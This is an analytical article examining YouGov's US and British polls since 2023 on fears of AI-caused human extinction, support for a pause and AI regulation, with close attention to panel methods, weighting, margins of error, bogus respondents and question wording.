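# YouGov's own polls on AI extinction risk and AI regulation since 2023

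## How YouGov makes a poll and who pays for it

YouGov is a British polling and market research company that has run online surveys since 2000. It has run them in the United States since 2006 and now does so in more than 50 countries. Journalists and researchers often cite its questions about artificial intelligence (AI) because few pollsters repeat such questions for years. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) lists two YouGov series among the few sources that show trends. Since the spring of 2023, YouGov has also asked Americans and Britons whether they fear that AI will end the human race, and whether they want AI development paused or regulated.

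### The two statements of 2023

Reason magazine reported that on 22 March 2023 researchers and executives, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, published an open letter warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". They asked AI laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. Critics replied that the letter overstated the risks and threatened useful research. Twelve days after the letter, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults three questions. One described the letter and asked about a six-month pause, and another asked how concerned people were that AI would cause the end of the human race.

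On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on AI risk. Its signers wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. YouGov had already asked Americans about extinction twice, so the statement did not prompt its first questions. But it put the idea on front pages, which is probably one reason pollsters kept asking.

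### From the panel to the published result

YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, which any adult can join to take surveys. According to YouGov's *Methodology*, the company recruits members through advertising and partnerships with websites, and pays them in points they can exchange for small sums of money. New members give their age, gender, education and similar details when they join. YouGov decides whom to invite to each survey and counts only those people's answers. Gallup notes that such panels are attractive because they are large, quick and cheaper than telephone, postal or face-to-face interviews.

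The obvious trouble is that people who sign up for surveys are not a random slice of the country. YouGov's main remedy is sample matching, which YouGov (2026) sets out in a technical note. The company starts from the American Community Survey, a very large government survey, and draws a random sample of people from its records. It never interviews them. For each person in that target sample, it looks for the panel member who resembles him or her most. Suppose the target sample contains a Hispanic woman of 52 with a college degree who is registered to vote. A panel member who is 50 and otherwise the same is a close match, and a man of 25 without a degree is a poor one. Formally, YouGov picks the panel member with the smallest distance

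D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

where each d is how far apart the two people are on one characteristic and each w is how much that characteristic counts. The outcome is a group of panel members who look, on everything YouGov measured, like a random sample.

Whether the matched panelists' opinions are also representative depends on an assumption that statisticians call ignorability. It holds if people who are identical on all the matching characteristics would, on average, answer the survey the same way whether or not they had joined the panel. The method also requires that opinions change gradually with those characteristics and that the panel includes people across the whole range of each one. YouGov considers ignorability plausible in most cases because it matches on many characteristics.

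Matching works less well for questions about technology than for most others. YouGov gives computer use as an example of something it cannot match on, because everyone on an online panel has used a computer. In April 2023, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. If people who join online panels use AI more than otherwise similar people who don't join, matching would not correct for that difference, and the 2023 polls would have overstated concern by some unknown amount.

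After the interviews, YouGov weights the sample, counting some respondents more than others so that it resembles the population. If college graduates make up 40% of a sample but 35% of adults, each graduate counts as 0.875 of a person. To weight on many characteristics at once, YouGov combines its respondents with the census records and fits a logistic regression, a formula that uses a person's characteristics to estimate how likely they are to come from the records rather than the sample. It sorts people into ten bands by that estimate and scales each band of respondents to match its share of the records. It may then adjust again by gender, race, education, age or past vote, and finally it trims the largest weights.

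According to the method notes under two of its US polls, YouGov interviewed 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April 2023 and 1,112 on 27–30 June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). It weighted both samples by gender, age, race, education, voter registration, turnout and vote in the 2020 presidential election, and "baseline" party identification, meaning the party a respondent had named in an earlier survey, before a fixed date. In 2025 it also weighted by 2024 presidential vote.

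The party targets changed between the two polls, from 33% Democratic and 28% Republican to 31% and 32%. This could create a false trend, but only a small one. If independents' answers fell halfway between those of the two parties, Democrats and Republicans would have to differ by more than 30 points on a question for the new targets alone to move its overall result by one point. YouGov also mentions sample matching in the 2023 note, but in the 2025 note it says only that it chose respondents "to be representative of adult U.S. citizens". It is unclear from the notes whether YouGov changed the procedure or only its description.

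YouGov then publishes the results, usually as an article with a topline, the sheet that gives each question's exact wording and the overall percentages. Breakdowns by gender, age, race, party, past vote, region and, depending on the poll, education or income follow the topline. The notes at the end of the sheet show how much the weighting adjusted the sample. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August topline, the weights run from 0.052 to 5.115, so the most heavily weighted respondent counted almost a hundred times as much as the least heavily weighted.

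### What the margin of error covers

The margin of error is the range within which chance in sampling would usually keep a result, here at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample of n people, and a question on which opinion splits evenly (the worst case), it is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

The margin of error is 0.7 points for 20,810 people and 3.1 points for 1,000. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so twenty times as many respondents cut it to somewhat less than a quarter.

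Weighting widens the margin of error, because a sample in which some people count five times and others hardly at all carries less information than an evenly weighted sample of the same size. A standard correction divides the number of respondents by one plus the square of the weights' standard deviation (when their mean is one). In August 2025 the standard deviation was 0.851, so the 1,128 respondents were equivalent to about 650, and the margin rose from 2.9 points to 3.8, the figure YouGov printed. The correction probably also explains why YouGov gave a margin of about 3% in April 2023 and about 4% in June 2025, although the later sample was larger. The earlier figure fits the formula without the correction. With weights as uneven as those of August 2025, the margin for the poll of 20,810 would be about 0.9 points.

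When two polls each have a margin of error of 3.8 points, the margin on the difference between them is about 5.4, so a rise of three or four points from one to the next may be noise. Margins are wider for subgroups. The August 2025 poll had 216 respondents aged 65 and over, which means a margin of nearly 7 points even before any correction for weighting.

All of this concerns only errors due to chance. YouGov acknowledges in its *Methodology* that surveys also suffer from the wording of questions, from differences between people who tend to take surveys and people who don't, and from respondents who try to look good. It adds that weighting cannot correct for characteristics left out of the weights. A bigger sample fixes none of these problems. If a question pushes people towards one answer, asking 20,810 of them gives a precise but skewed result.

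### False answers in opt-in panels

Some people who join a panel for the rewards click through surveys without reading them, or lie about who they are. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Pew Research Center, 2024) gives the best-known evidence. In February 2022 Pew, which recruits its own panel by randomly sampling home addresses, asked respondents in an opt-in survey whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share rounds to zero, but 12% of adults under 30 said they did, as did 24% of those who identified as Hispanic, compared with 2% of those who did not. Pew suspects that bogus respondents claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps to get past screening questions.

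Pew then checked an opt-in poll from December 2023 in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. It asked its own panel the same question, word for word, in January 2024, and 3% of under-30s agreed. The share of under-30s opposed to legal abortion in most cases was 48% in the opt-in poll and 23% in Pew's.

YouGov ran the December poll with The Economist, as the political scientist John Sides (2024) pointed out in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*. Sides, who uses YouGov in his own research, still defended the company. He wrote that polls from opt-in samples had been more accurate than random-sample polls in the 2020 presidential election, and that YouGov was among the better firms that use opt-in samples. But he agreed that readers should be wary of a single finding from a small subgroup on a controversial topic. Pew accepts that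 opt-in polls can do about as well as others at measuring voting intentions.

Bogus answers most distort the figures for rare opinions. If 5% of respondents answer yes or no at random, an opinion that 3% of people hold will appear to be held by more than 5%, while the figure for one that 43% hold will barely change. Concern about AI and extinction is common, so the national figures are fairly safe from this kind of error. Findings about young adults are more exposed to it. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned, twice the share among people 65 and over. Even if a quarter of those young respondents were bogus and all claimed to be concerned, 47% of the rest would still have been concerned. Removing false answers from the young could therefore shrink the age gap but would hardly erase it.

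YouGov has since admitted a serious failure in a 2024 British poll for the Bible Society, a Christian charity. The poll found that 12% of people went to church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018, with a rise among the young. But in the British Social Attitudes survey, which uses a random sample, the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who were Christian churchgoers went from 8% in 2018 to 6% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center. YouGov's first check of its poll found nothing wrong. In March 2026, the company reported in *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* that a second check had found enough fraudulent respondents to move the main result by a few points. They had got in because staff had not properly applied some of YouGov's anti-fraud measures. The company apologised and promised to run the survey again.

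YouGov says fraud was more common in this poll than in others of the time, partly because the design sought out young people from ethnic minorities, groups with few genuine panel members. It also says that under 1% of British panel members now fail its tests. YouGov's *How we ensure our samples reflect the real world* lists its current safeguards, which include checking devices and locations and requiring government ID from high-risk accounts. Outsiders cannot easily verify any of this, and neither could the client, the Bible Society. It had repeatedly asked for assurances about the method and received them, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*.

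A newer worry is that AI chatbots will fill in surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study by the survey firm Prolific, which flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies as probably not written by a human. At a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk, the figure was 16%. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who showed in 2025 that chatbots could get through such surveys, objected that Prolific has money at stake and has not let outside researchers test its detector.

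### Daily questions, longer surveys and trackers

YouGov's AI results come in several formats that differ in quality. On most weekdays, the company publishes a few daily questions that anyone can answer on its website. The live tallies there are unweighted. The final results appear within about a day and include only people who got the questions through an ordinary YouGov survey. YouGov weights these results by age, gender, race, education and party, but not by voting history, which it uses elsewhere. The poll of 20,810 Americans was a daily question. Longer surveys, such as the April 2023 follow-up and the June 2025 poll, usually have 1,000 to 2,000 respondents, take less than 20 minutes to answer and stay open for one to five days.

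A tracker is a question that YouGov repeats at intervals in the same words. On its tracker pages, the company draws a line through the results that smooths out random variation. This makes trends easier to see but can hide how far individual polls fall from the line.

### Own, news-partner and commissioned polls

YouGov pays for its own polls, its editorial staff write the questions, and the company decides what to publish. It says it aims to run neutral surveys that inform readers. It also has a commercial interest in being quoted. The June 2025 article, for example, ends by inviting readers to join the panel and get paid.

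Polls for news partners carry the names of both YouGov and the news organisation. YouGov does the interviewing and the news organisation reports the results, sometimes alongside an article on YouGov's site, as with the Economist poll behind *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). It is harder to find out who drafted a given question and who paid how much. The method note that CBS News (2026) printed under its May survey with YouGov gives the dates, the sample of 2,064 adults, the weighting and the margin of error of 2.7 points, but not who drafted the questions or who paid what.

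The client pays for a commissioned poll, chooses the subject, and typically brings draft questions for YouGov's researchers to edit. The client also decides whether and how to publish the results. An advocacy group can withhold results it dislikes, so published commissioned polls may overrepresent results that clients like, even when every question is fair.

YouGov also leaves questions out of the published results of its own polls. The August 2025 topline has 11 numbered questions and ends with a note that 66 more were not reported. YouGov's *AI* (2026), from spring 2026, has 30 published questions and 55 unreported ones. The unreported questions may be routine background items or questions on unrelated subjects asked in the same interview, but YouGov does not specify. Earlier questions can affect later answers, and a reader of the spring 2026 topline cannot tell what respondents were asked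 just before the question about the end of the human race.

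## What YouGov asked Americans in April 2023, and how much the wording mattered

### The poll of 3 April

In its first poll on AI and extinction, on 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) began by asking 20,810 US adults how likely it was that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls updated until 2024, 57% thought this likely and 23% unlikely, while 6% said AI was already more intelligent.

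Before asking the second question, YouGov told respondents that "more than 1,000 technology leaders" had signed the open letter, and quoted its warning about risks "to society and humanity". It then asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. 69% supported a pause (41% strongly), 13% opposed it and 18% were not sure.

Finally, YouGov asked how concerned Americans were that AI would end the human race. In total, 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat), while 40% were not very concerned (23%) or not concerned at all (17%). Another 13% were not sure.

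Objections followed within days, on social media and in the press. On 10 April, in *The Politics Of AI*, an episode of FiveThirtyEight's politics podcast, Druke (2023) discussed with colleagues whether the concern question was a good or bad use of polling. One complaint was that the pause question mentioned a thousand supporters and no critics. Another was that YouGov asked respondents whether they feared for humanity just after telling them that technology leaders did. The concern question also seemed to assume that AI could end the human race, and people who thought this absurd could only answer "not concerned at all".

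The word "concerned" is itself ambiguous. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Elsey and Moss (2023) pointed out that respondents could take the question in at least three ways: how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. YouGov could therefore count two people on opposite sides even if both put the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. One might say "not at all concerned" because the odds are tiny, while the other might say "very concerned" because everyone would die.

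Elsey and Moss also worried about pseudo-opinions, their term for the answers people give to be helpful when they have never thought about a subject. The worry seems fair, since few Americans had heard the question before that spring.

### YouGov's second poll

YouGov answered some of these complaints with a new poll of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the pause question to after the questions on extinction. It first asked how likely humanity was to end, from any cause, within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and how concerned people were about this. Then it asked how likely each of nine causes, including AI, was to end the human race. YouGov asked people how concerned they were about extinction from AI only if they had not called it "impossible". It took the list of causes from several sources, including an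 earlier poll in which respondents had named possible causes in their own words.

The result hardly changed. Again, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. One in ten said it was impossible. YouGov says another firm, Conjointly, asked the same question and got similar results.

The pause question probably didn't frighten people much in the first poll. If it had, I would expect concern to have fallen, and it didn't.

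But YouGov changed several things at once, and one change could have raised the total while another lowered it. Before respondents reached AI, they had answered a series of questions about the end of humanity, which may have made them more inclined to worry about it. With 1,000 respondents, a real difference of three points would also have been too small to detect.

More people counted as unconcerned when the second poll let them call extinction impossible. AI Impacts puts the share at 47%, including those who said "impossible", compared with 40% in the first poll. The share who were not sure fell from 13% to about 7%, so some sceptics may have chosen "not sure" in the first poll because no other answer fit their view. The shift makes the public look more divided, although the widely quoted figure stayed the same.

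### AI among nine threats

AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of the end of humanity, by the share of respondents who were at least somewhat concerned about each. Nuclear weapons and a world war tied for first at 66%, followed by pandemics at 53%, climate change at 52%, AI at 46%, an act of God at 42%, an asteroid at 37%, a global inability to have children at 31% and an alien invasion at 25%.

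This list helps clarify what respondents meant by "concerned". They must have been considering how likely each cause was, or at least how easily they could picture it, rather than mainly how terrible extinction would be. Everyone dies in all nine cases, yet concern about nuclear weapons was more than twice as common as concern about aliens. The answers on likelihood support this reading, since 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity, close to the 46% who were concerned about it. But an act of God seemed likely to 62% and concerned only 42%, perhaps because some believers expect the end of the world without dreading it. AI ranked seventh by likelihood, ahead of only infertility and aliens.

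The list also suggests that people readily tick "somewhat concerned". A quarter of respondents said they were at least somewhat concerned about alien invasion. One in ten said the same about all nine causes, and they make up more than a fifth of everyone concerned about AI.

Stranger still, only 43% had said they were concerned about human extinction in general. Anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also fear that something will. YouGov explains the result as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. In probability theory this is impossible:

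P(humanity ends because of AI) ≤ P(humanity ends)

A named cause can worry people more than the bare idea of extinction because it gives them something to imagine. Question order may also have contributed, because respondents answered the general question before they had thought about any particular cause.

Only 17% of respondents were unconcerned about all nine causes, so 83% were concerned about at least one. At least 40% of the sample therefore expressed concern about a specific way humanity could end after expressing none about the end of humanity in general. This is stronger evidence that wording mattered than AI's three-point lead over the general question, which would be weak by itself. Much of the concern in these polls appears only when the pollster names a cause, and this is as true of nuclear war as of AI.

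The same caution applies to the gap between adults under 30 and those 65 and over (60% to 30% on AI). The gap was about as wide for climate change, asteroids, aliens, acts of God and infertility, and slightly wider for extinction in general (62% to 29%). Among the younger group, 30% thought humanity would probably end within a decade, compared with 13% of the older group. Young and old agreed only on nuclear weapons and world war. So the gap on AI probably reflects how they think about the end of the world more than what they think about AI.

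### Three wordings of the pause question

YouGov ran a split-sample test of the pause question in its second poll, randomly giving each respondent one of three versions. This is a better way to study wording than comparing two polls. The first version asked only about a six-month pause. The second repeated the 3 April wording, which mentioned the letter and its thousand signers. The third added the objections of the letter's critics, including their view that AI research would bring large economic and social benefits.

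| Poll and wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April, letter only | 69% | 13% |
| 7–11 April, no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| 7–11 April, letter only | 61% | 19% |
| 7–11 April, letter and critics | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording "seems to have little effect here", at least for the versions it tested. That is more than the test can support. About 333 people saw each version, and with support near 60% the margin of error on the difference between two versions is

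1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 333 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 333) ≈ 7.4 points

Weighting widens the margin of error further. The printed margins in YouGov's *Emerging Technology* (2023), from later in April, and YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), from June, are between a tenth and a fifth wider than those of simple random samples of the same size. A similar adjustment here gives a margin of 8 or 9 points. Support was 4 points higher with the letter than without it, which is consistent with an effect of zero or of 12 points. The test does rule out a very large effect, such as a majority for a pause that exists only because the question mentions technology leaders.

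YouGov could have used the first poll to measure the effect of wording by dividing its 20,810 respondents among the three versions of the question. The margin of error on the difference between any two versions would have been about 2 points.

The largest gap in the table is between two groups who were asked the same question. Support for a pause under the original wording was 69% on 3 April and 61% about a week later, while opposition rose from 13% to 19%. The margin of error on the drop in support is about 6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The news may have contributed, since the letter was more recent on 3 April and more people may have heard from its critics by the following week. But when YouGov asked the bare question again on 1–5 June, 56% supported a pause and 20% opposed one, almost exactly as in April. If the news explains the drop, opinion must have shifted quickly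 in the first week of April and then stayed steady for two months.

The switch from adults to adult citizens can explain only part of the fall. Even if non-citizens made up a tenth of adults and every one of them had supported a pause, support among citizens on 3 April would still have been about 66%. YouGov also weights daily questions on fewer characteristics than its longer surveys, which could account for a few more points. Question order may have mattered too. In the first poll, the pause question followed one about AI overtaking human intelligence. In the second, it followed a list of catastrophes, which may have made AI seem less urgent by comparison. Or the list may have made people more cautious and hidden an even larger fall. YouGov's design cannot separate these explanations. Still, an 8-point gap between identical questions a week apart is a reason not to make much of small differences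 between polls, regardless of the published margin of error.

### Rethink Priorities' replication

On 14 April Rethink Priorities ran its own version of the poll. Elsey and Moss recruited 2,523 adults through Prolific, another opt-in panel, and kept the 2,444 who completed the survey and passed two attention checks. They then used multilevel regression and poststratification, which estimates from the sample how each kind of person would answer, such as a woman in her forties who lives in Ohio and has a degree, and weights each estimate by the number of such people in the country. AI Impacts cautions that Rethink Priorities may have an agenda, and that its decision to release a survey may depend on the results.

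In their question about the pause, Elsey and Moss wrote that "some" technology leaders, rather than more than a thousand, had signed the letter, and they included the view of others who disagreed. They estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause and 25% would oppose one, with 20% neutral and 4% unsure. They suggested that their more neutral wording may explain the lower support. The neutral option probably also drew some lukewarm supporters, but it cannot account for the whole difference, because 67% of people who took a side were in favour, compared with 75% for YouGov's version with both arguments.

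The two organisations got similar answers when they asked similar questions. Elsey and Moss found that 67% thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, or had already done so, compared with 63% in YouGov's first poll. Rethink Priorities' results on extinction look very different from YouGov's, but the similarity here makes it unlikely that Rethink Priorities had simply found a calmer group of people.

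Elsey and Moss replaced the concern question with two others. One asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves or on society. They estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% a fair amount and fewer than 10% a lot or more. The other asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a set period. Only 9% thought this at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. For both periods, the most common answer was "not at all likely".

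YouGov set no time limit, so some of the 44% who thought extinction from AI was likely may have had a very distant future in mind. The answer scales also differed. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten might choose "somewhat likely" from YouGov's list but "only slightly likely" from Rethink Priorities', and so count towards the total in only one of the polls. Results also varied widely when polls asked for a number. AI Impacts lists a survey by the polling firm Public First in March 2023 in which the median American, choosing from six options, put the risk of extinction from advanced AI at 1% over the next hundred years. In June, Rethink Priorities got a median of 15% for extinction by 2100. News coverage in between may have raised the figure somewhat, but a fifteenfold difference suggests that most people had no settled estimate to report.

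Elsey and Moss also considered whether respondents were hiding their fears to avoid seeming unhinged, or exaggerating them to avoid seeming naive. They asked people to guess what share of the public thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, since people who won't admit to an opinion may still attribute it to others. The median guess was 13%, slightly above the 9% who said they held that view themselves. The gap could mean that a few respondents kept quiet, or that people are bad at guessing what others think.

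None of this contradicts the 46% who told YouGov they were concerned. People can be concerned about a risk, such as a house fire, without thinking about it often. YouGov asked people to react to a catastrophe it named, while Elsey and Moss asked what was already on people's minds. Even the 28% who worried at least a fair amount were not necessarily worried about extinction. Worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting it to wipe out humanity, and Elsey and Moss suggest that harms such as job losses are easier to imagine. When they asked people to choose the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. That question didn't count people who would have put AI second, but the low figure fits the rest of their results.

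Elsey and Moss did not ask the worry question about crime or people's health, so it is hard to say whether 28% is low for a public issue. A later survey of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, an online magazine, comes closer to a comparison (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Some 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

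## How the answers have changed since 2023 in the United States and Britain

### American concern about extinction

YouGov has asked Americans the concern question in the same words since April 2023. The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell ten points by the end of 2024, but had almost returned to its original level by spring 2026.

| Date | Concerned | Sample | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
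| 3 April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 | adults |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% | 1,000 | adult citizens |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 | adults |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 39% | 1,073 | adult citizens |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 | adults |
| March 2025 | 37% | not stated | not stated |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 | adult citizens |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% | 1,099 | adult citizens |

The November 2023 figure comes from YouGov's daily question *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI…* (2023). The figure for the end of 2024 comes from Nanji's article *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* on the website MarketingProfs. YouGov mentioned the March 2025 result in its June article without giving a sample size.

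In every poll with a full breakdown, most people who were concerned were only somewhat concerned. The share who were very concerned was 19% in the first poll, 15% in March 2024, and 18% in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

YouGov reported the rise between March and June 2025 as a change in opinion, but chance could nearly account for it. If each poll had a margin of error of 4 points, the margin on the difference is

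√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

and the rise was 6 points. Even that depends on rounding, since published figures of 37% and 43% are consistent with a gap of anything from 5 to 7 points.

The longer fall and recovery are easier to trust. Concern fell by 10 points between 3 April 2023 and December 2024, and the margin of error on that difference is only about 4 points because the April sample was so large. Concern then rose by 9 points between December 2024 and spring 2026, which also exceeds the margin of about 5.5. Measuring from the lowest poll probably exaggerates the rise, because the lowest of several polls is probably low partly by luck. Averaging polls reduces this problem: the three from March 2024 to March 2025 average 37% and the two after them average 44%, a difference of almost 7 points with a margin of less than 4.

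The polls also differed in their weighting and in the questions that came before this one. In the spring 2026 topline, the concern question is the last of 30, after a list of fifteen possible harms from AI. The share of people who said they were not sure rose from 13% in the first poll to 18% in spring 2026, but leaving them out does not change the pattern. Among people who gave a definite answer, 53% were concerned in April 2023, 48% in November 2023, 47% in March 2024 and 54% in spring 2026.

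Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. This result doesn't belong in the table because the wording covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI. Concern should therefore have been at least as high as when YouGov asked about AI a month later, but it was 4 points lower. That difference is within the margin of error, though it fits the pattern of April 2023, when naming a cause produced more concern than a general question did. Including the 41% in the series would create a dip in early 2026 that came from the wording.

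### What moved along with it

The simplest explanation for the fall is that the open letter and the extinction statement dropped out of the news after 2023. The polls don't test this, but other YouGov questions help narrow down what happened next.

The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society was 42% in March 2024, 34% in December 2024, 40% in March 2025, 41% in April, 47% in June and 46% in spring 2026. YouGov described the rise from December 2024 to June 2025 as a steady increase, but much of it was a return to the earlier level. The same people answered this question and the question about concern over extinction in December 2024, so a sample that was unusually relaxed about AI would have lowered both results. That can't fully explain the low results, because concern about extinction was still only 37% in the March 2025 poll.

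Between March and June 2025, the share of Americans who were very concerned also rose by about 5 points for each of several other harms, including deepfakes, dependence on technology and a loss of human creativity. This looks like growing concern about AI in general rather than a new fear of extinction. The increase did not extend to work. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, then rose to 41% in spring 2026. The share of workers concerned about losing their job or having their hours or pay cut hardly changed, from 35% in July 2023 to 36% in spring 2026.

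The recovery in concern about extinction also does not seem to come from a growing belief in superhuman AI. The share of Americans who thought AI was already more intelligent than people or likely to become so was 63% in April 2023, 58% in March 2024 and 54% in spring 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, this belief, if anything, weakened while concern about extinction rose.

People who say they know a great deal about AI tend to be more worried. Nanji puts concern among them at 49% at the end of 2024, compared with 36% overall. But only about one in ten Americans claimed that much knowledge in March 2024. If the share was similar in the later poll, the 49% is based on about 110 people and has a margin of error of at least 9 points. Adults under 30 were almost three times as likely as older adults to claim this knowledge (20% to 7%), and they were also the most concerned age group in 2023, so age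 may explain much of the difference in concern.

### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to be concerned about AI causing human extinction, at 42% and 45%. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% for liberals but was 44% for conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Sampling error is unlikely to have produced a gap of 17 points. If the September poll included about 300 people from each group, roughly the number of Republicans in the spring 2026 sample, the margin of error on the gap would be about 10 points after weighting. If liberals make up a quarter of adults, a 19-point rise among them adds nearly 5 points to the national figure. Unless moderates had become less concerned, Americans as a whole were probably more concerned in September 2026 than in 2023.

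The party divide may have opened between August 2025 and spring 2026. In August, 43% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats felt negative about AI (YouGov, 2025). The following spring, 51% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans expected it to have a negative effect on society. These are different questions, and each gap is about as large as its margin of error, so they only hint at a reversal. In all the 2026 results, though, Democrats were more worried. They were more concerned than Republicans that a technology would end humanity (46% to 37%), and in a September poll by YouGov and The Economist, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

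One possible reason is distrust of the people in charge. In early 2026, half of Republicans trusted the US government at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, compared with 29% of Democrats. For the military, the figures were 77% and 47%. Democrats were also far more worried about the effects of technology on the environment, inequality and discrimination. These attitudes explain a dislike of AI better than a fear that AI will kill everyone. But some respondents may use the extinction question to express general disapproval, which political scientists call expressive responding. In that case, part of the 61% reflects views of AI companies and the government, and the figure could shift again when the party in power changes.

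Some of the change may also come from a change in who calls themselves a liberal, since YouGov did not follow the same people from 2023 to 2026.

### Regulation in the United States

Americans are far less divided over regulation. In spring 2026, YouGov found that 75% wanted AI to be more regulated, with 48% wanting much more regulation and 27% somewhat more. Only 4% wanted less, 9% wanted no change and 11% were not sure.

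Fear of extinction cannot be the main reason for this. In the same sample, 45% were concerned about extinction, so at least 30% of Americans wanted more regulation without having that concern. The pattern by age also suggests this. In 2023 adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and over to be concerned about extinction, but in 2026 the older group was more likely to want regulation, by 83% to 68%.

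Concern about the fifteen harms in the spring 2026 poll is a more likely source of the demand for rules than concern about extinction. Each harm concerned at least 65% of the people asked about it, and deepfakes concerned 81%. The reinforcement of social biases had the smallest share of people very concerned, at 37%, which was still about twice the share very concerned about extinction.

Support for regulation in general is a poor guide to support for particular policies. YouGov also asked whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, and 31% supported this while 40% opposed it. Another 30% were not sure, almost three times as many as on the general question. At least 6% of the sample must have both wanted more regulation and supported the block, because there were too few other respondents to account for all of its support. These views seem to conflict,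 but people who held both may prefer one national law to fifty state laws, or they may have misread the question, in which "oppose" is the answer that favours state regulation.

Americans are clearer about liability. When someone uses an AI system to produce content that encourages self-harm, 74% would hold the company that made the system legally responsible, either alone (23%) or together with the user (51%). For libellous content, the total was 67%.

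The nearest recent evidence on support for a pause is CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published in September 2026, which found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This doesn't show whether support for a pause has changed since 2023, because a six-month halt falls between slowing development and stopping it.

### Britain since 2016

The British figures go back further, to 2016, when YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list and 5% chose "robots/artificial intelligence". The share was 7% in February 2022 and 17% when YouGov (2023) repeated the question shortly after the Center for AI Safety's statement. AI was the only cause on the list to have gained since the previous year. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change with 38% and pandemics with 29%.

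More Britons named AI as a possible cause of human extinction, but the share who thought humanity was likely to be wiped out in their lifetime stayed at around one in ten.

Support for preparing against AI grew much faster. The share of Britons who thought the government should develop realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. Support for plans against other threats on the list was similar or higher, at 62% for meteorites, 64% for volcanic eruptions or tsunamis, and above 80% for nuclear threats, pandemics and climate change. Agreeing that a government should have a plan commits the respondent to very little, and most people seem willing to agree for almost any disaster.

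In a separate survey at about the same time, 68% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate the development and use of AI effectively.

In that survey, 17% also said the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI was its apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society. YouGov asked again in November 2023, in the week when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety and warnings about human extinction were back in the news. *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports almost the same results, 18% and 50%.

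A later YouGov poll, of 1,287 UK adults in December, found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity (29% very concerned and 45% somewhat), while 20% were not concerned. Wording probably accounts for more of the gap between this figure and the American 45% than any national difference does. A "threat to humanity" can mean much less than "the end of the human race", and "could eventually" makes it easier to agree. Americans also give high figures when the wording is closer to the British one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

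British views on taxing work done by AI instead of people divide by party. In a spring 2026 YouGov poll, 47% of Britons supported such a tax and 20% opposed it. Support was between 55% and 58% among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green, 38% among Conservative voters and 34% among voters for Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives. The tax is mainly about jobs and public money, so the split doesn't show that the British left is also more afraid of extinction.

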